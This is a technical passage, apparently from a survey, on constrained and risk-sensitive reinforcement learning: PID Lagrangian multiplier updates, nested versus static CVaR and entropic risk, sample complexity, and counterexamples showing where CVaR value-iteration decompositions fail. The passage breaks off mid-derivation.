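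The main theorems use a policy step that makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where Q is the penalised value of the action under the current policy, including the bonus. For a fixed λ, each step reduces the error in Q by a factor of γ. Dual descent takes enough of these steps to make the error negligible before it changes λ.

A single step per round can also be enough if λ changes slowly, because the previous policy is then already close to the new target. Lu and colleagues combine the errors in the values and the action probabilities into one measure. They show that a round with K = 1 multiplies this error by at most (1 + γ)/2 (0.95 at γ = 0.9) and adds at most an amount proportional to the change in λ. Small multiplier steps therefore keep the policy close to its target as λ changes.

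A second analysis gives a faster rate if the first policy is already accurate. Let ℓ be the largest error in the logarithm of any action probability. One policy step reduces the error to at most ℓ²γ/(1 − γ) when ℓ is small enough. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 9ℓ², which is below ℓ only if ℓ < 1/9, so the method needs an accurate first policy. Each further step squares the error again, so the number of policy steps required is of order ε^(−(2 + 3/2ᴷ)). The exponent is −3.5 for K = 1 and −2.75 for K = 2, and approaches −2 as K grows.

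The table compares these rates, leaving out logarithmic factors. The last column shows how much the work grows when the permitted error ε is halved.

| Method | Policy steps | Growth when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | ε⁻⁶ | 64 times |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent, entropy only | ε⁻⁴ | 16 times |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent, both terms | ε⁻² | 4 times |
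| Lu and colleagues, one policy step per round | ε⁻⁵ | 32 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step, good start | ε^(−3.5) | 11 times |

Ding and colleagues' optimistic method is in theory much faster than any of these, taking on the order of log²(1/ε) steps, but this rate relies on the stronger assumptions above. Lu and colleagues assume Slater's condition but do not need every state to be a possible starting state. The two papers disagree about whether the older regularised method needs the assumption about starting states. Ding and colleagues state that it does not, while Lu and colleagues list it among the methods that do.

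The rates in the table hold when there are finitely many states and the values of each policy are known exactly. Approximating the values adds an error that depends on how well the chosen class of functions can represent them.

Lu and colleagues first tested their method on the one-state example with a limit of 0.3. It settled at the optimum, while an established primal-dual method was still oscillating after 1,000 rounds. In two grid problems with 21 and 25 states, their method with K = 1 also converged faster than five other last-iterate methods, all tuned by grid search. These problems are very small, and they leave large control tasks to future work.

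### The multiplier as a controller

Before most of these last-iterate theorems, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) treated the oscillation as a control engineering problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. The policy's cost is the quantity to control, the limit is its target and λ is the control signal. The usual update to λ adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control.

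Integral control tends to respond late. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The multiplier is then too high, and the cost falls too far. Stooke and colleagues observed this when training simulated robots, with the multiplier and the cost oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart.

They replaced the update with

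λ = max{0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂}.

Here Δ is the current violation C(π) − d, I is the running total of violations, which cannot fall below zero, and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term K_P Δ responds to a violation immediately and shrinks as soon as the cost falls. The derivative term K_D ∂ responds to a rising cost even before it reaches the limit. The integral term is still necessary because Δ and ∂ are both zero at the solution, so only the integral term can hold λ at the correct value there. With a proportional term alone, the one-state example would need a permanent violation of 1/K_P to keep λ at 1.

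Stooke and colleagues explain the benefit with an equation that John Platt and Alan Barr derived in 1988. It describes gradient updates with small steps as an oscillator damped by the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the one-state example, both are linear in p, so there is no damping until the proportional term adds some.

The size of K_P affects convergence. Suppose the policy in the one-state example takes gradient steps of size 0.1, and K_I is also 0.1. With K_P = 0, the distance to the solution grows by 0.5% per step. With K_P = 0.1, the update is the same as using an optimistic multiplier with an ordinary policy, and the distance hardly changes. With K_P = 1, the distance shrinks by about 5% per step. This explains how a larger proportional term can work even though Moskovitz and colleagues showed that one optimistic player is not enough.

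The method requires the policy to change gradually. If the policy were fully re-optimised after every update, no controller could make it settle at p = ½, because any λ other than 1 gives a cost of 0 or 1.

In the robot experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I, and the derivative term reduced overshoot. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis to future work. In a small test by Ding and colleagues, the controller hardly oscillated but its reward was far from optimal. But all the methods in that test used the same step size, so better tuning might have helped.

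### What followed

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, dropped the derivative term and applied the proportional term to a moving average of the violations. They proved that this form includes the common momentum methods as special cases. Ordinary momentum makes the oscillation worse because it corresponds to a negative K_P, which makes the multiplier rise more slowly when the violation is getting worse. For example, a step size of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9 correspond to K_I = 0.1 and K_P = −0.9.

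On a classification problem with a known solution, Sohrabi and colleagues' controller was the only method tested that reached the optimal multipliers. A proportional term also amplifies noise in the measured cost. In a test with fairness constraints, the multipliers were unstable until the researchers averaged the violations over many rounds.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) connects the controller to the augmented Lagrangian method, a much older technique that subtracts a quadratic penalty, (κ/2)(C(π) − d)², from the Lagrangian while the limit is active. This replaces λ with λ + κ(C(π) − d) in the gradient, so the penalty acts as a proportional term. Guarantees for the older method therefore carry over to the controller, but only if the policy takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. Otherwise, the controller may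 miss solutions that the augmented method would find.

The quadratic penalty also breaks the tie in the one-state example without moving the solution, because it is zero when the cost equals the limit. With κ = 1 and full optimisation in each round, λ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, and the policy is then exactly p = ½. In a process with many steps, however, the penalty depends on the square of the expected total cost, which is not a sum of per-step terms. The problem is then no longer an ordinary decision process, even for a fixed λ, and value iteration cannot solve it directly.

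## What happens when risk is measured at every step?

Applying a risk measure at every step keeps the Bellman operator a contraction if the measure satisfies two simple conditions. CVaR and entropic risk satisfy them, so value iteration solves the nested version of either. But the solution can be far more cautious than it would be if the measure were applied once to the whole return, and learning it can take a very large number of samples.

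### The nested recursion

The standard formulation comes from a 2010 paper by Andrzej Ruszczyński. It replaces the expectation in the Bellman operator with a one-step risk measure σ, which depends only on the probabilities of the next state:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ σ(V(s′)) }.

A policy's value from the start is therefore r₀ + γσ(r₁ + γσ(r₂ + …)). Ruszczyński proved that T is monotone and a contraction with factor γ, and that its fixed point is the best nested value any policy can achieve. *Semismooth Newton Methods for Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (Gargiani, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) restates these results for processes with finitely many states.

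The contraction proof needs only two properties of σ:

- If X is never less than Y, then σ(X) ≥ σ(Y).
- Adding a constant c to every outcome adds c to the risk measure: σ(X + c) = σ(X) + c.

Let d be the sup-norm distance between V and W. Then V ≤ W + d in every state, so σ(V) ≤ σ(W + d) = σ(W) + d. Swapping V and W gives σ(W) ≤ σ(V) + d. The risk measure therefore never increases distances, and discounting multiplies them by γ. As in the ordinary proof, the reward cancels and the maximum over actions does not increase distances.

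Both properties matter. The mean minus half the variance satisfies the second but not the first. If the next value is certain to be 0, this measure gives 0. If it is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the measure gives 50 − 1,250 = −1,200, even though no outcome is worse. Changing one state's value by 100 moves the result by 1,200, which is more than any ordinary discount factor can offset.

CVaR has both properties because it is an average of the worst outcomes. *Contractivity of Bellman Operator in Risk Averse Dynamic Programming with Infinite Horizon* (Kopa and Šmíd, 2022) proves the contraction for all coherent risk measures, including CVaR. Coherent measures must also scale with the outcomes, so that doubling every outcome doubles the measure. Entropic risk doesn't scale this way, but the proof above doesn't use scaling. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026)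 uses the same argument to show that the nested entropic operator contracts by γ for every value of the risk parameter, unlike its undiscounted counterpart.

In the engine example, nested CVaR at α = 0.5 counts only the worse half of outcomes, so it treats a good engine as certain to wear out if the owner keeps it. The equations become V(good) = 1 + 0.9V(worn) and V(worn) = −0.5 + 0.9V(good), so V(good) = 2.89 and V(worn) = 2.11. The best policy is still to replace only a worn engine, but the value of a good engine falls from 5.34 to 2.89.

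### What nested CVaR optimises

CVaR at level α is the lowest expected value an adversary could produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/α, with the probabilities still adding up to 1. Under nested CVaR, the adversary may reweight the probabilities this way at every step.

Suppose each of 100 independent steps loses 1 with probability ½, without discounting. At α = 0.5, the adversary can double the probability of every loss, which makes each one certain. The nested CVaR is therefore −100, an outcome with a true probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Static CVaR at the same level is the mean of the worse half of the totals. The totals are distributed symmetrically around −50, at an average distance of 3.98, so the static CVaR is −53.98.

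A milder level at each step does not solve this in general. At α = 0.926, nested CVaR also gives −54 for 100 steps. But over 1,000 steps it gives −540, while static CVaR at level 0.5 gives about −513. Nested CVaR adds the same risk adjustment at each step, so its distance from the mean grows in proportion to the number of steps. The distance for static CVaR grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck in independent steps partly cancel.

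The nested objective still has the advantage that some stationary policy is optimal and Bellman's principle of optimality holds. Gargiani and colleagues also show that policy iteration for nested risk, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, is a form of Newton's method. This helps explain why it converges faster than value iteration, although evaluating a policy now requires solving nonlinear equations.

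Unlike CVaR, entropic risk gives the same static and nested values in the 100-step example, −51.25 at β = 0.1 and −62.01 at β = 1. This is because, without discounting, the static calculation can proceed one step at a time, as in exponential value iteration. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) states that the two objectives agree without discounting for its whole class of risk measures, which includes CVaR. The CVaR values of −100 and −54 in this example show that the claim is wrong for CVaR.

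### Discounting separates the two entropic objectives

Let G be the discounted return from the next step onwards, so that the total return is r + γG. Then

E[exp(−β(r + γG))] = exp(−βr) E[exp(−(βγ)G)].

The static objective therefore evaluates G with the risk parameter βγ instead of β. Each further step multiplies the parameter by γ, so after t steps it is βγᵗ. Discounting makes later gambles smaller, and entropic risk is almost neutral towards small gambles. The nested recursion instead applies the full β to the next state's value before discounting it.

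This can change the best policy. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe an example that Jaquette published in 1976, with γ = 0.5 and β = 1. At every other step, the decision-maker chooses between two options. Option f gives no reward now and a reward of 8 at the next step with probability 0.5. Option g gives a reward of 1 now and a reward of 8 at the next step with probability 0.1.

| Policy | Expected return | Static entropic value | Nested entropic value |
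|---|---|---|---|
| Always f | 2.67 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| Always g | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| g once, then always f | 2.07 | 1.64 | 1.17 |

A different option is best in each column. Under the static objective, option g is better only while the risk parameter is above 0.456. The parameter is 1 at the first decision but 0.25 at the second, two steps later, so the best policy switches to f. If the decision-maker solved the static problem again at the second decision, the parameter would reset to 1 and g would look better, which contradicts the original plan.

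Jaquette proved that, with finitely many states, some optimal static policy eventually stops changing, because the risk parameter shrinks towards zero and the problem becomes almost risk-neutral. This also suggests a way to compute the static solution. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that changing the risk parameter by Δ changes the entropic value of a gamble by at most ΔD²/8, where D is the range of its outcomes. One can therefore solve the risk-neutral problem first, then work backwards for T steps with the parameters βγᵀ⁻¹, …, βγ, β. If returns have a range of 10, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the remaining error is at most 12.5 × 0.81ᵀ, which is below 0.01 after 34 steps. Each backward step is a contraction, but the operator changes between steps, and the resulting policy depends on time.

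### How large the gap can be

Jonnalagadda and colleagues use the same inequality to compare the static and nested values of a fixed policy. For a risk-averse decision-maker, the nested value is never higher than the static one, and the gap is at most

βγD² / (8(1 − γ²)),

where D is now the range of the nested values over all states. The bound adds up the effect of using β instead of the smaller parameter at each later step.

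If the process that loses 1 with probability ½ at every step continues forever, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the expected total is −5, the static entropic value is −5.64 and the nested value is −6.20. The gap between the static and nested values is 0.56, close to the bound of 0.59, which uses D = 1 because the state affects only the current loss.

If the nested values are unknown, we know only that D is at most the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 10 here. The bound then rises to 59, which is useless because every possible total lies between −10 and 0. With this limit on D, the bound grows roughly with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). A small gap is therefore plausible when the next state has little effect on future values, but the general theory does not guarantee a small gap over long horizons.

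### Sampling inside a logarithm

A learning algorithm usually sees sampled next states instead of their probabilities. This causes no bias in the ordinary Bellman update for a fixed policy, because the value of one sampled next state is correct on average. The nested entropic update needs

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βV(s′))],

and the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of an average. With a single sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave V(s′). Averaging many such estimates then gives the ordinary expected value, with no risk aversion at all.

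Consider again the gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, with β = 1. If an algorithm estimates the expectation from a few samples and then takes the logarithm, its average estimate is:

| Samples per estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 4.77 |
| 100 | 2.35 |
| True value | 2.30 |

About 35% of batches of 10 samples contain no bad outcome, and each of those batches gives an estimate of 10. For a risk-averse decision-maker, this bias is always optimistic. When the number of samples is large, the bias is inversely proportional to it.

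Rearranging the equation avoids the problem. For a fixed policy, the nested entropic value satisfies

E[exp(βδ)] = 1, where δ = (V(s) − r)/γ − V(s′).

The expectation is now on the outside, so an algorithm can use one sample at a time, lowering V(s) when exp(βδ) is above 1 and raising V(s) when exp(βδ) is below 1. Without discounting, this is the update Su and colleagues use in their Q-learning method.

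Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, turn the undiscounted version into a loss function for neural networks, exp(βδ) − βδ − 1. Its average is lowest when the equation above holds. The usual squared error, δ², would instead train the network to predict the ordinary expected value. A common alternative, the squared error between exponentials of the values, has the right minimum, but for small errors it multiplies the loss by exp(−2βV). At β = 1, the same error counts about 500 million times as much at V = −5 as at V = 5. In trading problems with known solutions, they found that their loss outperformed the alternatives.

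### How many samples are enough?

A learner still needs to observe rare outcomes after the bias is removed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) analyses a method that uses a simulator of the process to draw the same number of next states for every state and action. The method estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies of these samples, then runs nested value iteration on the estimated model.

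With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that all the estimated values are within ε of the truth, with high probability, after a total number of samples of order

SA / (ε²β²(1 − γ)²) × exp(β/(1 − γ)),

leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming a small ε. An earlier analysis of the same method by Mortensen and Talebi had exp(2β/(1 − γ)). They also proved a lower bound for any method, which has the same form as the new result but without the factor (1 − γ)² in the denominator. The exponential part is therefore unavoidable in the worst case.

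The exponential arises because a value can be as high as 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the next state almost always has this value but occasionally has value 0. The bad state then has exp(β/(1 − γ)) times as much weight as the good one, so it can dominate the entropic average even if its probability is only about exp(−β/(1 − γ)). A sampler would need about exp(β/(1 − γ)) draws to see the bad state once. Bahrami and colleagues improved the earlier bound by using the fact that exponentials with a small average must also have a small variance.

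At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 22,000, compared with 485 million in the earlier bound. At γ = 0.99, it is about 3 × 10⁴³. The operator still contracts by γ, so the number of sweeps grows only moderately. The difficulty is estimating the model accurately enough for those sweeps to be useful. To keep the factor manageable over long horizons, β has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − γ.

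The proven upper bound for finding a good policy is larger than the one for estimating its value by a factor of S or 1/(1 − γ)², whichever is smaller. The value bound is also not the best possible as β approaches 0 and risk aversion vanishes. There it grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), while the known optimal rate for the ordinary problem grows with the third power.

Tabular Q-learning stores a separate number for each state-action pair and doesn't need a simulator or a stored model. Jonnalagadda and colleagues report that Thoppe and colleagues derived two such algorithms for the fixed-parameter recursion in 2026. According to the same account, Naskar and colleagues then proved finite-time bounds for both algorithms when the samples come from a continuing run of the process, so each sample depends on the previous one.

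### An actor-critic and its surrogate loss

Large problems need value estimates that generalise between states. In November 2026, Jonnalagadda and colleagues presented an actor-critic method for this purpose. The critic estimates the nested entropic value of the current policy as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. The actor tries small random changes to the policy and moves it in the direction that has the better estimated value.

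To avoid the logarithm, the critic uses an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan. Let p be the true distribution of the next state and W = −βV. For any other distribution q,

log E_p[exp(W)] ≥ E_q[W] − KL(q‖p),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far q is from p. The two sides are equal when q is a version of p that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

The critic can't compute the divergence without knowing p, so it replaces the penalty with log q(s′) at the observed next state. It also trains q to predict the next state, which moves q towards p instead of towards the distribution that makes the inequality exact. If q reaches p, the critic's equation, converted back to units of reward, is

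V(s) = r + (γ/β)H(s) + γE[V(s′)],

where H(s) is the entropy of the next state, a measure of its unpredictability. The adjustment for risk has disappeared, and an entropy term has taken its place. Jonnalagadda and colleagues describe this term as a penalty on noisy transitions. That is true of W, but dividing by −β to recover V turns the penalty into a bonus when the decision-maker is risk-averse. At γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, a transition that depends on a fair coin toss earns a bonus of about 62. The bonus does not affect the policy if it is the same everywhere, but otherwise it can favour unpredictable states.

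The main learning guarantee concerns the critic's own surrogate loss, the average squared error in its modified equation plus a penalty on large parameters. If that penalty is strong enough, the loss has a single minimum. With unbiased gradients and suitable step sizes, the expected squared distance from the parameters to that minimum falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Jonnalagadda and colleagues separate the remaining distance to the true nested value into four errors:

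| Error | Cause | Does more training remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | The parameters have not reached the minimum | Yes, at a rate of 1/√t |
| Approximation | The features and the parameter penalty restrict the values | No |
| Model | q differs from the true transition probabilities | Not necessarily |
| Relaxation | The modified equation replaces the logarithm | No |

The relaxation error is zero if transitions are deterministic, but then there is no transition risk to measure. Any gap between the nested and static objectives is in addition to these four errors.

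Jonnalagadda and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, with five training runs each. On a grid beside a cliff, the risk-averse agent stayed furthest from the edge and took 17.0 steps on average, compared with 15.0 for the risk-seeking one. The grid's transitions are deterministic, so the only randomness came from the policies. In a test on share prices from 2021 to 2023, all three risk-averse settings made money, while the risk-neutral setting lost 90%. The setting chosen on 2020 data returned 22%, less than the 47% from a rival method that learns the distribution of returns and applies CVaR to it. These tests compare the behaviour of the trained policies and do not measure how close the critic came to the true nested values.

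## Why can value iteration for CVaR converge to the wrong answer?

Unlike nested CVaR, static CVaR has no Bellman equation on the original states. Whether a run is in the worst α share depends on all its rewards, but the current state does not include the earlier ones.

Two methods keep the static CVaR objective and add one number to the state, either the current risk level or the return so far. Both lead to operators that contract by a factor of γ, yet value iteration can still converge to the wrong answer. It can converge to a value that no policy achieves when the state includes the risk level, and it converges to zero from the usual starting point when the state includes the return so far.

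### Tracking the risk level

The dual form of CVaR writes the adversary's reweighting in symbols, with ξ for the factor on each outcome's probability:

CVaR_α(X) = min E[ξX], subject to 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

For static CVaR, an outcome is a whole run, so the limit of 1/α applies to the product of all the multipliers along the run. Suppose the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to s′ by ξ(s′). After that move, the remaining multipliers can multiply to at most 1/(αξ(s′)). This is the limit for CVaR at level αξ(s′), so the risk level changes from α to αξ(s′).

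In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone turned this into a form of value iteration. They added the current level y to the state, which gives the operator

(TV)(s, y) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ min_ξ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) },

where each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and the new probabilities P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) add up to 1.

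In the game of two coin tosses that each pay 10 for heads, the static CVaR at level 0.5 is 5 and the nested CVaR is 0. Under this recursion, the adversary can double the probability of tails on the first toss from 0.5 to 1. But the level then also rises to 1, where CVaR is the ordinary mean, so the second toss is worth 5. No other choice of multipliers gives a lower total, so the recursion returns the static value of 5.

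The operator is a contraction with factor γ because the permitted multipliers depend on y and the transition probabilities but not on V, and the operator takes an ordinary average under the new probabilities. The method is also convenient to implement because the level always lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to divide into a grid. Several later algorithms used the recursion, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

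The recursion, which is based on a decomposition that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler published in 2016, gives the correct static CVaR for a policy that does not depend on the risk level. It can give the wrong answer when it is also used to choose the actions.

### A value that no policy achieves

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. The process starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. State s₂ gives a reward of 10. In s₁, action a₁ gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise, while action a₂ gives a reward of 0. The risk level is 0.5.

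Under a₁, the worst half of outcomes contains all the losses (probability 0.2) and some of the 10s (probability 0.3), so the CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. Under a₂, the worst half consists entirely of zeros, so the CVaR is 0, which is the best achievable.

In the recursion, let w be the probability that the adversary assigns to s₁. With these numbers, the risk level in s₁ is also w. The table gives the reweighted value of each action for several choices of w:

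| w | Value with a₁ | Value with a₂ | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all w | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The true CVaR of each action is the lowest value in its column. The recursion takes the larger value in each row and then the lowest of those, which gives 4, but no policy has a CVaR of 4.

The recursion makes this error because it takes the maximum and the minimum in the wrong order. It lets the action depend on w, using a₂ when w is below 0.6 and a₁ when it is above. But the reweighting is only a way to calculate the mean of the worst outcomes after the policy is fixed, so a real decision-maker in s₁ has no w to respond to.

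Choosing the action after the adversary moves is never a disadvantage, so the recursion can overestimate the best CVaR but never underestimates it. Value iteration still converges to a unique fixed point, but that point is the solution of a game where the action can respond to the adversary. A finer grid of risk levels therefore brings the computed value closer to the game's value of 4, not to the best CVaR of 0.

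The example contradicts two theorems in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* and later results that relied on them. Hau and colleagues thank Chow for comments that inspired their paper.

### A suboptimal action

The recursion could still pick the right action in that example, because a₁ and a₂ tie at w = 0.6. A second example from Hau and colleagues removes this possibility. The start and the risk level are the same, but s₂ now pays 200 and s₁ offers three actions:

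| Action in s₁ | Payoff | True CVaR at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −600 with probability ¼, otherwise 600 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | −100 or 400 with equal probability | 50 |

The recursion computes a value of 100 and picks a₁ or a₂, although a₃ is the best action. It doesn't pick a₃ at any starting level. In s₁ alone, a₂ has the highest CVaR at levels below 0.5, and a₁ does at levels above 0.5. But for the whole problem, a₃ is best at every starting level between 0.375 and 0.6875.

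The loss has no upper bound. If the stakes of a₁ rise from 600 to 10,000, the computed value is still 100 and a₁ still ties with a₂ at level 0.5, but the true CVaR of choosing a₁ is −2,350.

### Other risk measures

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) also has a dual form, but its constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's probabilities and the original ones. In 2022, Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai proposed a recursion for EVaR that updates the risk level the same way the CVaR recursion does. Hau and colleagues show that this recursion can give the wrong value even when each state has only one action.

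In their example, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the risk level is 0.75. Because no risk level can exceed 1, the recursion lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad outcome only to 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, which gives a value of 0.33. The divergence limit allows a probability of 0.86, so the true EVaR is 0.14. Hau and colleagues derive a correct recursion for evaluating a fixed policy, but like the CVaR recursion, it fails when used to choose actions. The EVaR method of Su and colleagues avoids this problem because it maximises over both the risk parameter β and the policy.

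Value at risk (VaR) is the only one of the three measures for which the recursion finds the best policy. VaR at level α is the highest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most α. One can calculate it by dividing the permitted probability α among the possible next states so that the lowest of their VaRs is as high as possible. Dividing α and choosing an action are both maximisations, so their order doesn't matter. However, VaR ignores how bad the outcomes below the threshold are.

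### Why the computed value is too high

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) explain the failure by asking when the recursion evaluates a given policy correctly. They consider policies that choose an action based on the state and the current risk level. Running such a policy requires updating the risk level after each transition, using the multipliers the recursion computed. The evaluation gap is the recursion's value minus the true CVaR when the policy is run this way.

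The gap is never negative. Multiplying the step-by-step multipliers along a run gives a valid multiplier for the whole run, so the recursion minimises over some of the reweightings that define the true CVaR, but perhaps not all of them. The gap is zero exactly when at least one of the worst reweightings of whole runs can be split into steps. This requires assigning a risk level to every point in every possible run so that three conditions hold:

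1. The level starts at α and ends at α times the run's multiplier.
2. At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by the original transition probabilities, equals the current level.
3. At each assigned level, the policy picks the action that the run actually contains.

In the example with three actions, the recursion's policy in s₁ takes a₁ at levels above 0.5 and a₂ otherwise. The computed multipliers leave the level at 0.5, so the policy takes a₂ and the return is 0 or 200 with equal probability. The true CVaR doubles the probability of the runs that return 0, so by the first condition those runs must end at level 1. Only one state can follow a₂, so by the second condition the level in s₁ must also be 1. But at level 1 the policy would take a₁, which violates the third condition. The computed value is therefore 100, while the true CVaR is 0.

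If a policy ignores the risk level, the third condition holds automatically and there is no gap. Some policies that use the level also have no gap. For example, the policy that takes a₃ at levels of 0.5 or more and a₂ at lower levels has a computed value of 50, which is correct and also optimal. Value iteration rejects this policy because the incorrect value of 100 is higher.

The conditions explain the failure but are hard to use as a test, because checking them requires knowing the worst reweighting of whole runs, which already determines the true CVaR. Simulating the policy many times and averaging the worst runs would detect a gap more directly.

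### One risk level, three best actions

A main attraction of the recursion was that one policy might be optimal for every starting level. Godbout and Durand use the same example to prove that this is impossible in general, whichever algorithm looks for the policy. For each starting level below, they take the best action and work out the risk level it implies in s₁:

| Starting level | Best action in s₁ | CVaR | Risk level in s₁ |
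|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | a₃ | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | a₁ | 133 | 0.5 |

A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level would have to take three different actions for the same state and level. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each starting risk level of interest. They leave open whether, for a single starting level, every policy that uses the history has an equivalent without an evaluation gap.

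### Tracking the return so far

The second method starts from a different formula for CVaR, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(0, η − X)] }.

Here η is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For the gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, with α = 0.2, a threshold of 10 has an average shortfall of 1 and gives 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, which is the CVaR. Other thresholds give lower values, such as 2.5 for a threshold of 5 and −3 for a threshold of 12.

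The formula maximises over η, and the decision-maker maximises over policies, so the order of the two doesn't matter. One can find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for each threshold, and then pick the best threshold. In the three-action example, this gives the correct action at all three starting levels:

| Starting level | Best threshold | Shortfall of a₁ | Shortfall of a₂ | Shortfall of a₃ |
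|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 600 | 300 | 600 | 450 |

The thresholds differ even though the risk level in s₁ is always 0.5. Godbout and Durand say this approach handles only one starting level at a time. But if value iteration covers every threshold, a single policy can work for every starting level, with only the initial threshold changing.

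Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott built a Bellman operator on this formula in 2011. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) restates it for rewards. The augmented state is (s, z), where z starts at −η and records how far the return so far is above or below the threshold η. If R is the discounted return still to come, the aim is to maximise E[min(0, R + z)], which is minus the expected shortfall below the threshold.

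After a reward of r, the remaining return is R = r + γR′, where R′ is the return from the next state. Therefore

min(0, r + γR′ + z) = γ min(0, R′ + (r + z)/γ).

The new value of z is (r + z)/γ, which keeps it in current terms in the same way as the budget in Sauté RL. The operator is

(TV)(s, z) = maxₐ γ E[V(s′, (r + z)/γ)].

An optimal policy for static CVaR may have to depend on the history. If the state includes z, a stationary policy is enough, because z contains everything about the past that matters.

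### One operator with two fixed points

Rewards affect this operator only by changing z, so if V is zero everywhere, TV is too. The operator is also a γ-contraction on bounded functions, so zero is its only fixed point there, and value iteration converges to zero from any bounded initial function.

The correct value function is also a fixed point, but it is unbounded. When z is so negative that no return can reach the threshold, min(0, R + z) equals R + z, which falls without limit as z falls. Having two fixed points does not contradict Banach's theorem, which guarantees a unique fixed point only within a given space. The sup-norm distance between the zero function and the correct one is infinite, so they cannot both belong to a space where all distances are finite.

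Bäuerle and Ott's guarantee applies only to functions that never decrease as z rises, increase by at most 1 per unit of z, and have the form c(s) + z when z is negative. The last condition suits rewards that are never positive, because a negative z then stays negative. Any two functions in this class differ by a bounded amount, since the z cancels. The operator maps the class to itself, and value iteration within the class converges to the correct values.

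A process with one state and a reward of −1 at every step shows how much the start matters. Let γ = 0.5, so the total return is −2 and the correct value is min(0, z − 2). The function min(0, z) is a suitable start. The table follows the value at z = −10 from this start, and from the same function with all values below −100 replaced by −100:

| Sweep | Starting from min(0, z) | Same start, cut off at −100 |
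|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −11 | −11 |
| 2 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| 3 | −11.75 | −11.75 |
| 4 | −11.875 | −6.25 |
| 5 | −11.94 | −3.125 |
| Limit | −12 | 0 |

At first the cut-off affects only values far from z = −10, and the two columns are identical for three sweeps. But each sweep takes the value at a more distant z and halves it, so the cut-off soon affects every value in the table.

Starting from zero, as most implementations do, is worse because the first sweep changes nothing, so the algorithm stops and reports convergence. The computed expected shortfall is then zero for every threshold, which would mean that the CVaR is infinite.

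The problem is hard to avoid in practice because any finite table is bounded. Value iteration also converges to zero on a grid that replaces out-of-range values of z with the nearest edge. Muni and colleagues add that it is unclear how to keep a neural network or a Q-learning method inside the restricted class. The operator also gives a learner no feedback until a run ends, so the learner gets none if the process never ends.

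### Spreading the reward over the run

Muni and colleagues fix the method by subtracting the unbounded part of V, which gives U(s, z) = V(s, z) − min(0, z). U measures how much the future return R changes the final result. Adding R to z changes min(0, z) by at most |R|, so if no reward exceeds r_max in size, the correct U lies between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ).

Substituting V = U + min(0, z) into the old operator gives the new one:

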